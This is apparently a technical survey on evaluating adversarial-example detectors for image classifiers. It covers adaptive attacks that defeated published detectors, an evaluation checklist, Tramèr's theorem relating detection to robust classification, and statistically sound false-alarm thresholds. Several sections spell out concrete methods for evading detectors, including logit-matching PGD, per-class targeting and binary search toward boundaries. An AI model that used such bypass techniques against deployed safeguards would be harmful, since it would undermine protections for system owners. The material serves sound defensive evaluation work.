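Almost no new defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all were by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences, some of them detectors and others classifiers meant to withstand attack. They got past all thirteen, although a few kept some of their robustness. Most of the designers had tested their defences with adaptive attacks that were too weak. The three detectors below failed in different ways.

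A detector by Roth and colleagues adds random noise to the image and checks how much the gaps between the logits change. They reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the standard attacks all produce unusual images. PGD makes the classifier far too confident, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops so close to the class boundary that a little noise changes the label. To make an image that was ordinary in both respects, they recorded the logits of an unaltered image from another class and used PGD to push the attacked image's logits towards the same values. The detector then caught 17% of attacks, and it caught none when they also averaged over the random noise at each step.

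Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class, and their system consults only the detector for the class the classifier picks. A high score means the detector accepts the image. Their adaptive attack tried to raise the score of any wrong-class detector, so it could end up targeting one that the system never consulted. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class in advance, fooled the classifier into picking it, and then worked only on raising the matching detector's score. They did this for all nine wrong classes and kept the best result. At a false positive rate of 5%, the share of images that withstood the attack fell from 30% to 11%.

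Hu and colleagues flag an image if its label is unstable under noise or if it lies unusually far from a class boundary. Their own attack on this detector summed four objectives without tuning the weights. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler attack. They made a confidently misclassified image, which passes the noise check, then used a binary search along the straight line back to the original to find a point that was also close enough to a boundary. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

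Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that adaptive attacks also defeat most recent defences for language models.

### What training against adaptive attacks achieves

Older types of detector do no better today. In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four of them on CIFAR-10, each through its own score, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They attacked their own verifier the same way. The verifier, the second network described earlier, flags an image when it gives a low probability to the classifier's chosen class.

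| Detector | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 2.7% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Energy | 1.9% | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Logistic model of inner activations | 3.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Verifier | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |

An AUC near zero means that the detector scores attacked images as *more* normal than ordinary photographs. The attack kept lowering the score long after it was too low to trigger an alarm. Flagging suspiciously low scores wouldn't help, because the attacker could stop earlier. Carlini and Wagner had already done this in 2017 against a detector based on the density of ordinary images. Their objective gave no credit for making an image look more normal than the median training image.

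The verifier does much better, but it still accepts more than half of the successful attacks. If the owner can tolerate an FPR of only 1%, it catches 21.5%. (The bypass rate in the table comes from the verifier's own class thresholds, so it and the TPR don't add up to 100%.)

Its advantage comes from its training. At each training step, seven steps of PGD alter an image so that the classifier picks a chosen wrong class and the verifier loses confidence in the right one. The verifier then learns to give the altered image its original label. The attacks it trains on change as it changes. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this adaptive training, the AUC fell from 81.7% to 1.0% and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. This is probably because the verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, so if it then trains only on ordinary images, whatever fools the classifier will usually fool the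 verifier too.

The "signatures" that give Vashagh and Razavi-Far's method its name did not improve detection. They are patterns of activity inside the classifier that are typical of each class, and the method records them and steers the training attacks towards them. Without the signatures, the AUC was higher (83.2% instead of 79.1%) and the bypass rate was lower (51.1% instead of 57.2%). The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on ordinary images. So the verifier is mostly a second classifier that has learned to resist attacks, as one might expect from Tramèr's theorem that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

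Training used only ℓ∞ attacks, and the protection did not extend to every kind of alteration. Under a Carlini–Wagner-style attack with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, the bypass rate was 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN. These high rates are partly due to the looser budget, which is enough to change every value in images this small by about 14/255.

On STL-10, the third collection, the same attack had a bypass rate of only 37.6%, which may have more to do with a weaker attack than with a stronger verifier. STL-10 photographs measure 96 by 96 pixels, nine times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, so a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 3.0, spread evenly, changes each value by less than 5/255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't say whether they kept the photographs at full size, but the system took about four times as long per image on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the STL-10 images were larger.

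### How to run the test

AutoAttack can't do this job by itself because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, it doesn't apply directly to systems that can reject an input. To get round this, Vashagh and Razavi-Far used AutoAttack to produce starting images, then ran 80 further steps of PGD against the classifier and verifier together. Tramèr and colleagues also argue that no automatic tool will ever be enough, because every defence has its own weak point. Still, most of the failures above suggest a check that any owner can make.

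1. Write down the exact rule that produces the verdict, then look for the cheapest way around it. Leave out of the objective anything that doesn't affect the verdict.
2. Attack each detector through its own score. Images built against one detector may well get past another: at least 99% of those that Gursoy and Mansard built against TriScore also escaped five simpler detectors. But if such borrowed images fail, that is weak evidence of robustness.
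3. Try a range of values for λ and several objectives. The attack can raise the classifier's error, close the gap between the right class and a wrong one, or imitate the inner features of an ordinary image. Aim at each wrong class in turn, and keep the best result for every image.
4. Deal with any part of the detector that has no usable gradient. The tester can substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or use an attack that needs only the system's outputs. If the detector is random, average the gradient over many draws at every step.
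5. Measure the finished images to confirm that they are within the budget, and report how often the attack fooled the classifier, because the bypass rate leaves out the failures. If an attack fools the classifier on 20% of images and the detector accepts all of those, the bypass rate is 100%, but only 20% of attempts got through.
6. Include attacks and distance measures that played no part in training.
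7. Add steps and random restarts until the result stops changing. For Yin's detectors, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps to 200 and used ten restarts, which lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.
8. Run the same attack on a detector that is known to be weak, such as classifier confidence. If that detector seems to hold up as well, the attack probably isn't working.

A failed attack and a robust detector both produce a low bypass rate, so an evaluator needs to look for other signs that the optimisation went wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found several such signs in the published tests of the thirteen defences, some of which are not detectors.

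| Warning sign | Where it appeared | What a better attack or a closer look found |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the defence barely helps the attacker | A defence that blends each input with random images had 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack and 63% under an attack that ignored it | Taking the gradient through the blending step cut accuracy to 44%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence |
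| A huge budget is still not enough | A classifier for MNIST digits kept some accuracy when attacks could change every pixel by half its full range, enough to turn any digit into a plain grey square | Random changes, repeated a few thousand times, brought accuracy below 50% |
| The error jumps about instead of rising steadily | A network with deliberately jagged outputs had a reported accuracy of 50% under attack | Averaging the gradient over many nearby images cut accuracy to 0.16% |
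| Two similar objectives give very different results | In the tests of Hu's detector, one version of PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time and another 32% | The designers' code left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient |

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a detector is robust. It rules out the mistakes that people have made so far.

### How strong were the attacks in 2026?

Several papers from 2026 include adaptive attacks, but the attacks vary a good deal in strength.

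*USAD* (2026) introduces a detector that judges a batch of images together. Its adaptive attack adds up the classifier's errors on all the images and subtracts one detection statistic for the whole batch, with no weight to balance the two terms. TriScore's results show how much can depend on that weight. If the statistic is an average over the batch, each image has less influence on it as the batch grows, while its influence on its own classification error stays the same. With 100 images, the attack might therefore put nearly all of its effort into fooling the classifier. A high detection rate against this attack would be weak evidence of robustness until someone had tried other weights.

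GraphRectify, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed to carry a detector over to a replacement classifier, includes weights for the two goals. They tested it with four attacks on the classifier and detector together: a single step of FGSM, 20 steps of PGD, 40 steps of a Carlini–Wagner-style attack and 100 steps modelled on APGD. Their main finding is that GraphRectify has a higher AUC, averaged over all the tests, than a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. This average is a reasonable way to compare two detectors but a poor guide to security, because a real attacker would not use the four attacks equally often. An owner needs the result for an attacker who picks whichever attack works best on each image. GraphRectify also trains only on attacks against the classifier, so its training data include no images built to lower its own score.

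The response-profile detector compares an image with 70 general text prompts. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report an AUC of 98.9% on CIFAR-10 when the PGD attack did not target the detector. In a separate test, with attacks optimised against each detector, the AUC was 82.4%. Older detectors also did fairly well in that test, with Mahalanobis distance, for example, reaching 74.1%. But when the same two researchers attacked a version of Mahalanobis distance for their verifier paper a month later, its AUC was 0.6%. The tests are not directly comparable, because one used CLIP and the other a conventional classifier, and the two versions of Mahalanobis distance may differ in detail. Still, the gap is so large that the attack on the CLIP-based detectors was probably weak, and a stronger one might well reduce the 82.4% substantially.

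The verifier's test is the most convincing of the four. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran 80 steps of PGD and of APGD against the classifier and verifier together, and also tested the refined AutoAttack images. They checked that every image was within its perturbation budget, and the attacks fooled the classifier 96% to 100% of the time. The bypass rates for the three ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 were within half a percentage point of each other, so it is unlikely that any one of them failed to optimise.

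The three attacks share a limitation, since each attempt aimed at a single chosen class. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer could try all nine and keep whichever worked. Tramèr and colleagues did this to Yin's detectors, which had also been trained against attacks, and corrected the objective as well. Together, the two changes cut the share of images that withstood the attack by almost two thirds. Nobody seems to have tried this on the verifier, so it is safer to assume that a well-informed attacker could get past it more than 57% of the time.

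## Checking whether a claimed detection rate is plausible

Attacking a detector properly takes the trained model and a lot of work, and most readers of a paper have neither the model nor the time. Tramèr devised a check that needs only the published error rates. It rests on a theorem that one can build a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2 from a detector that withstands every attack within ε. That classifier may be far too slow to run, but readers can still compare its implied robustness with that of existing classifiers, which researchers have been measuring for years. If a detector's published figures imply a classifier far more robust than any that anyone has built, the attacks in the paper were probably too weak.

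### Turning a detector into a classifier

In the theorem, the classifier and its detector form one system that returns either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The *robust risk with detection* is the share of images on which the system is not robust, and the robust accuracy with detection is the remaining share. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as a failure, so a system can't do well by rejecting everything. For a classifier that never rejects, robust accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly whatever alteration the attacker makes within ε.

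Suppose a system is robust at ε on 90% of images. The new classifier takes an image x̂, which may have been altered, and proceeds as follows.

1. Run the system on x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, pick a label at random.

To see why this works, take an original image x on which the system is robust, and let the attacker move it by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may end at some other accepted image x′. But the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route) gives

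d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of the original, where every image the system accepts gets the right label. The new classifier is therefore right wherever the attacker puts x̂, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least 90%. It is also at least as accurate as the old system on unaltered images, since it copies every label that the system returns.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit five times, so that the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111. The receiver can detect up to four flipped bits, because it takes five to turn one valid message into the other. If at most two bits are flipped, the receiver can also correct the message by choosing the nearer valid one. The code can therefore detect twice as many errors as it can correct. In the theorem, the original photographs correspond to the valid messages.

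Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector labels the input x̂, searches within ε/2 of it for any image that the classifier labels differently, and rejects x̂ if it finds one. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε to produce x̂, and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, which is a contradiction. The detector also rejects unaltered images that lie too close to a class boundary, so it answers correctly on only as many unaltered images as the classifier could defend at ε/2.

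Detection at ε and classification at ε/2 are therefore equally hard if computing time doesn't matter, but in practice it does. At ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take about nine levels, so an exhaustive search would have to cover about 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search would be quicker but might find nothing.

A classifier with record robustness would be nearly as surprising if it were too slow to run as if it were fast. Tramèr's reason is that robustness seems to be limited by a shortage of data, not computing power, and the construction uses the finished detector as it is, with no more training examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one artificial task, a robust classifier needs extra data however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training (training on freshly attacked images) can reach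 100% robust accuracy on the training images, though it does much worse on new ones. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, but nobody knows how to use a slow search to get around the lack of data.

### The check, and fourteen published detectors

The theorem leads to a calculation that takes a few minutes.

1. Find the classifier's error rate on ordinary images, the detector's FPR and the share of attacks it misses, with the last two at the same threshold. An AUC alone is not enough.
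2. Subtract all three from 100%. This gives a lower limit on the robust accuracy with detection that the figures imply. It is a lower limit because an image that fails in two ways counts twice.
3. Halve the perturbation budget, keeping the same distance measure.
4. Look up the best robust accuracy of any classifier on the same dataset at the halved budget.
5. If the implied figure is much higher, either the designers have made a breakthrough in robust classification without mentioning it or a better attack would lower their detection rate.

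Raghuram and colleagues, for example, reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks at an FPR of at most 20%, with an ℓ2 budget of 4. The classifier's error rate was 5%, so the implied robust accuracy is at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a budget of 2. Raghuram and colleagues also tested the detector on MNIST digits at a budget of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the digit with another one.

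Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. The table shows seven of them.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
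| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | ℓ∞ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best real one. Tramèr describes the gap as far beyond the state of the art. That is true of most of them, but for one detector outside this table the gap was only 7% against 5%.

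Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated the results as if they covered every attack. A designer who had claimed only to catch particular attacks could fairly object.

The check can give a reader reason to doubt a result, but passing it doesn't establish that a detector works. Roth's detector passed, since its implied 66% was well below the 79% that classifiers had reached, yet the adaptive attack described earlier evaded it completely.

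### Finding a current record to compare with

Tramèr's 79% for CIFAR-10 at 4/255 dates from 2021, and classifiers have improved since. The top classifier on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, gets 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best entry from 2021 got 66.56% under the same attack. RobustBench has no ranking for CIFAR-10 at 4/255, but the top classifier's accuracy there must lie between 73.71% and 93.68%. If its accuracy falls with the budget roughly as the 2021 classifier's did, it would be about 85%.

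Gaps like this are common. RobustBench has four lists: CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 and at ℓ2 0.5, CIFAR-100 at ℓ∞ 8/255, and ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). They allow an exact comparison only for detectors tested at twice those budgets. For other detectors, the reader has to either accept a range or attack a published robust classifier at the missing budget, as Tramèr did.

The records can also be too high. Bunzel gives 75.28% as the best CIFAR-10 result, from a classifier called MeanSparse. RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, because a stronger attack lowered its accuracy, and ranks it second.

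Robust accuracy also has a rough upper limit, because some altered images no longer clearly show the original object. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the current leader, three members of the research team tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled all the others correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. A detector with a robust accuracy of 95% at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that is more accurate at 8/255 than these three people were. The comparison is loose because the attacks targeted the network, not the people.

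### Two detectors from 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a verifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Subtracting the classifier's error rate (7.02%), the FPR (5.55%) and the bypass rate (57.23%) from 100% leaves 30.2%, but this counts some images twice. Multiplying the three success rates, which assumes the failures are independent, gives 0.930 × 0.945 × 0.428, or about 38%. Even 38% is probably too high, since a stronger attack could raise the bypass rate.

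By the theorem, this implies a classifier with a robust accuracy of at most roughly 38% at 4/255, which is plausible. A classifier in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reached 62.12% robust accuracy at that budget after a low-compute form of adversarial training that takes a single gradient step per image.

A robust classifier is a detection system that never rejects, so its robust accuracy at 8/255 can be compared directly with the verifier's. RobustBench lists 87 classifiers with robust accuracy above 38% at that budget. One of them is a ResNet-18, the same architecture that Vashagh and Razavi-Far used, and it has a robust accuracy of 52.48%. It labels 85.71% of ordinary images correctly, while the verifier's system accepts and correctly labels about 88%. An owner who can retrain the classifier may therefore do better with a robust one.

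The verifier may still suit an owner if withholding an answer does less harm than giving a wrong one. Robust training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel estimates that robust CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 are on average 7.6 points less accurate on these images than conventional classifiers of the same or a similar architecture.

VoteAlign gives a very different result if we assume its detection rate also holds for adaptive attacks. In Wan and Yang's test at 3/255, 3,066 of 5,000 attacks fooled CLIP, and the detector missed one of them. At its measured FPR, the detector would flag only one or two of the 5,000 unaltered photographs. The system would therefore be robust on at least 61% of the photographs, and the theorem would give a classifier with 61% robust accuracy at 1.5/255.

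That number isn't a record, since Bunzel's best ImageNet classifier keeps 62.12% accuracy at 4/255, a much larger budget. But the implied classifier would lose implausibly little accuracy. It would stay right on all but two or three of the 3,066 photographs that CLIP labelled correctly until the attack. Bunzel's best classifier labels 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, so at 4/255 it loses about a fifth of its correct answers. The smaller budget would explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it, since the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with little compute lost about a seventh of its correct answers at 2/255, with only ten classes to tell apart.

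The small amount of training data makes this even harder to believe. VoteAlign was trained on only 8,000 pairs of photographs, whereas the CIFAR-10 leader needed 300 million extra synthetic images to reach 73.71%. Since the theorem's construction adds no training data, a few thousand attacked photographs would have to be enough to make CLIP almost perfectly robust at 1.5/255. Wan and Yang don't claim this, and the check gives a strong reason not to extend their 99.97% to adaptive attacks.

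### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector for a task that has no fast robust classifier. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks for which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning a robust classifier takes an impractical amount of computation, but a practical detector might still exist. A task could also have a fast robust classifier but no fast detector, because building a detector from a robust classifier requires a slow search too. For photographs, nobody knows whether efficient detection is easier or harder than the theorem suggests. The best evidence comes from defences with mathematical proofs, where a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, which roughly fits the theorem.

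The factor of two also means that a detector could be more robust than a classifier at the same perturbation size. If the best CIFAR-10 classifier does keep about 85% accuracy at 4/255, a detector given enough computing time could reach 85% at 8/255, about eleven points more than the same classifier manages there without rejecting anything. In exchange, the detector would answer correctly on only about 85% of unaltered images.

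The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover stickers or other patches. People usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Two patches in opposite corners don't form one larger patch, so the step from ε/2 + ε/2 to ε fails.

### Abstaining after seeing the whole batch

Rejection can achieve much more under different assumptions. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) drop the perturbation budget and let the attacker submit any inputs, but the learner sees the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding which ones to answer.

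They also assume that the true labelling rule gives yes-or-no answers, stays the same between training and testing, and belongs to a known class of rules. The VC dimension d measures how flexible that class is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval can include two points and leave out a third between them.

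The learner trains a rule h on n labelled examples. An attacker who knows h, the training data and the learner's algorithm then takes n ordinary test inputs and replaces as many as they like. Finally, the algorithm, called Rejectron, selects the test inputs on which to accept h's predictions.

1. Among the rules in the class that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
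2. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch (ε here is an error limit, not a perturbation budget), reject every input on which the two rules differ and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise stop, and use h to label everything that remains.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When Rejectron stops, the remaining inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the batch. The true rule belongs to the class and agrees with h on the training examples, so if h got more of the remaining inputs wrong, step 1 would have found the true rule, or one that disagreed with h even more, and Rejectron would have continued. Rejectron rejects few ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training example, and unaltered test inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

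Suppose the correct label is "yes" for numbers from 2 to 7 and "no" for all others. The "yes" examples in training run from 3 to 5, the nearest "no" examples are 1 and 8, and h labels only numbers from 3 to 5 "yes". An attacker fills a tenth of the batch with 6s, which h wrongly labels "no". A classifier that labels numbers from 3 to 6.5 "yes" fits the training examples just as well but disagrees with h on every 6. If ε is below 10%, Rejectron will reject the 6s because the training examples are consistent with either label for 6. It does this without determining which label is correct.

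With probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of errors in the batch and the share of the original, unaltered test inputs that Rejectron would reject are at most

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For intervals with δ = 0.05, this limit is 7.6% with n = 10,000 examples and 0.9% with a million. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, which even a small neural network might have, the limit stays above 100% until there are about 53 million labelled examples and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no algorithm can do much better. In their experiments on handwritten letters, a simplified version of the method rejected mostly the attacker's inputs and the capital letters that were missing from training.

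This kind of guarantee could suit a website that reviews each day's uploads overnight, but it doesn't help with a single image that needs an answer now. An attacker can find one input that h gets wrong and that looks ordinary by itself, then submit it a thousand times. The repetition makes the group suspicious, but a detector that judges each input separately can't detect the repetition. Even with the full batch, the guarantee limits the share of errors but doesn't identify them. An attacker may need only one wrong answer, and a limit of 7.6% allows up to 760 in a batch of 10,000.

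## Setting the threshold so that false alarms stay below a limit

Most owners have few real attacks on which to tune a detector's threshold, so they decide how many false alarms they can tolerate and set the threshold using a calibration set of ordinary inputs. With the right rule for choosing the threshold, this keeps the false positive rate (FPR) under a stated limit with known confidence, whatever the detector computes, but the most common rule doesn't provide that guarantee.

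### Why a percentile falls short

For a 1% false positive rate, people usually score the calibration set and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that 1% of those scores lie above it. The 95th percentile is also common. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), a paper on inputs unlike the training data, mentions an earlier detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ordinary data.

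A percentile of the calibration scores can differ from the same percentile of all future scores. If the calibration set contains too few high-scoring images, the threshold will be too low and the FPR on later inputs will be above the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, measured how often this happens. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 ordinary scores from a bell curve, and in each one chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the ordinary scores exceeded. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averaged the FPR over five parts of the data, did no better.

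*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* claims a 2% limit on the false positive rate (FPR) of its detector, SAEgis, but sets the threshold at a percentile of only 100 scores, two of which lie above it. Even if later images come from the same source, the true FPR will average about 3% across calibrations, exceeding 2% in about two thirds of them and 6% in about one in twenty. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) uses the same kind of rule for a different task, but warns that the FPR on test data may differ from the target and reports the FPR it measured.

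Some designers use the highest calibration score as the threshold, so the size of the calibration sample determines the false positive rate. A new ordinary input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it scores higher than all N calibration inputs with probability 1/(N + 1). *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of systems that detect computer intrusions, found this rule in use. In one case, calibrating on a subsample of a day's data instead of the whole day raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464, although the detector and its test scores were the same.

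*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a standard inequality to limit how far the true FPR can exceed its target when the threshold is set at a percentile. With m calibration inputs and a target q, the true FPR is at most q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) with probability at least 1 − δ. For SAEgis's 100 images and δ = 5%, this upper bound is 15.6%. Reducing the second term to one percentage point would take about 18,400 inputs. The bound is loose because it covers every possible threshold at once, and an owner who needs only one threshold can get a much tighter bound.

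### Conformal p-values

The conformal p-value of a new input compares its score with n calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is at most α, the target FPR. Suppose n is 1,000 and seven calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score. Then p = 8/1,001, or about 0.8%, and a detector with a 1% target flags the input.

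If the new input is ordinary and comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,001, just under 1%. This holds for any score, even a useless one, and requires only that the inputs be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Tied scores make the p-values larger, so they can't push the FPR above the target.

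With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with a 1% false-alarm target can never raise an alarm if it has fewer than 99 of them. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of language models that screen for phishing, notes that calibration only picks a point on the score's existing ROC curve and doesn't improve how the score ranks inputs.

The 1% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have drawn, but the owner draws one set and may use it for years. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes how much the true FPR varies from one set to another. If no scores are tied, the true FPR follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 1,000 inputs and a 1% target, that is Beta(10, 991).

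| Calibration inputs | Range of the true FPR in 90% of calibrations (1% target) | Chance that it exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% to 3.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.6% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 0.84% to 1.17% | 49% |

Using more inputs to set the threshold brings the true false positive rate (FPR) closer to the 1% target, but it still exceeds 1% nearly half the time. The relative spread of the true FPR shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of inputs and α is the target FPR, so a 0.1% target needs ten times as many inputs as a 1% target for the same relative precision.

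### The Neyman–Pearson rule

An owner who has promised a customer at most 1% false alarms will want a threshold that is very likely to keep the rate within that limit. The owner can set one with the Neyman–Pearson rule in the paper by Tong and colleagues. The owner chooses a limit α for the FPR and a tolerance δ for the chance of exceeding it, sorts the n calibration scores from lowest to highest, and uses the k-th score as the threshold. The detector flags any input that scores strictly higher.

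To find k, let q be the score that exactly a share α of all ordinary inputs exceed. Nobody knows q, but the true FPR can exceed α only if the threshold is below q. That means at least k of the n calibration scores fell below q. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the chance of exceeding the limit is

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The rule takes the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ. Here is how it compares with the other two methods for 1,000 calibration inputs and a limit of 1%.

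| Method | Calibration scores above the threshold | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 10 | 1.1% | 58% |
| Conformal p-value | 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| Neyman–Pearson, δ = 5% | 4 | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The extra confidence requires a higher threshold under the Neyman–Pearson rule, so the detector misses more attacks than it would if the owner knew q exactly. A larger calibration set recovers most of this loss. With 10,000 inputs, the rule leaves 83 scores above the threshold and the average FPR rises to 0.84%.

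Conformal p-values give the same threshold if the owner lowers the cut-off. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a cut-off at which the Beta distribution assigns a probability of at most δ to values above α. In the example, that means flagging inputs whose p-value is at most 5/1,001, which are exactly those that score above the 996th calibration score.

The formula also gives a minimum sample. The safest available threshold is the highest calibration score, for which v(n) = (1 − α)ⁿ. If even that is more than δ, no calibration score will do. The owner therefore needs

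n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Limit on the FPR | Minimum inputs, δ = 5% | Minimum inputs, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

SAEgis's 100 images are too few for its 2% target at either tolerance. Reducing δ to a fifth of its value requires about 50% more inputs, while reducing the false-alarm limit to a tenth requires ten times as many.

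An owner with fewer inputs than the minimum could assume a shape for the distribution of scores. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020) do this in *Neyman-Pearson classification* for data that follow bell curves, which removes the need for a minimum sample size. They had in mind problems such as rare diseases, where a study may include only 31 patients of the important type. The assumption is risky for a detector of adversarial examples, because a 1% limit depends on the far tail of the scores, and a small sample contains almost no information about the tail's shape.

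### VoteAlign's threshold

VoteAlign's false-alarm limit comes from this rule, which Wan and Yang applied with n = 50,000 photographs, α = 0.1% and δ = 5%. On average, 50 scores would lie above the true cut-off q, so a plain percentile would leave 50 above the threshold. The rule sets the threshold at the 49,962nd lowest score, which leaves 38 above it. The chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds 0.1% is just under 5% at that rank and more than 6% one rank lower.

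With 38 scores above the threshold, the true FPR should average 39/50,001, or about 78 false alarms per 100,000 images. The averaged score of VoteAlign's three heads produced about 77 per 100,000, before the SVM cancelled most of them. Wan and Yang applied the rule only to this averaged score, but the limit also holds for the complete detector because the SVM can only cancel alarms.

Wan and Yang also tried smaller calibration sets. With 3,000 images, barely more than the minimum, the threshold is the highest score in the set, so one odd photograph can change it a lot. VoteAlign's measured FPR ranged from 0.007% to 0.036% across sets of this size, but only from 0.024% to 0.031% across sets of 20,000. Increasing the set size from 3,000 to 10,000 images also reduced the variation in the TPR by 92%. An owner should therefore collect several times the minimum number of images if possible.

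### Testing many inputs together

Suppose a website checks 10,000 uploads each night. At an FPR of 1%, it will flag about 100 ordinary uploads whether or not anyone has attacked it. If a person has to review every alarm, the owner may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the FPR. The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of this share, which counts as zero on a night with no alarms.

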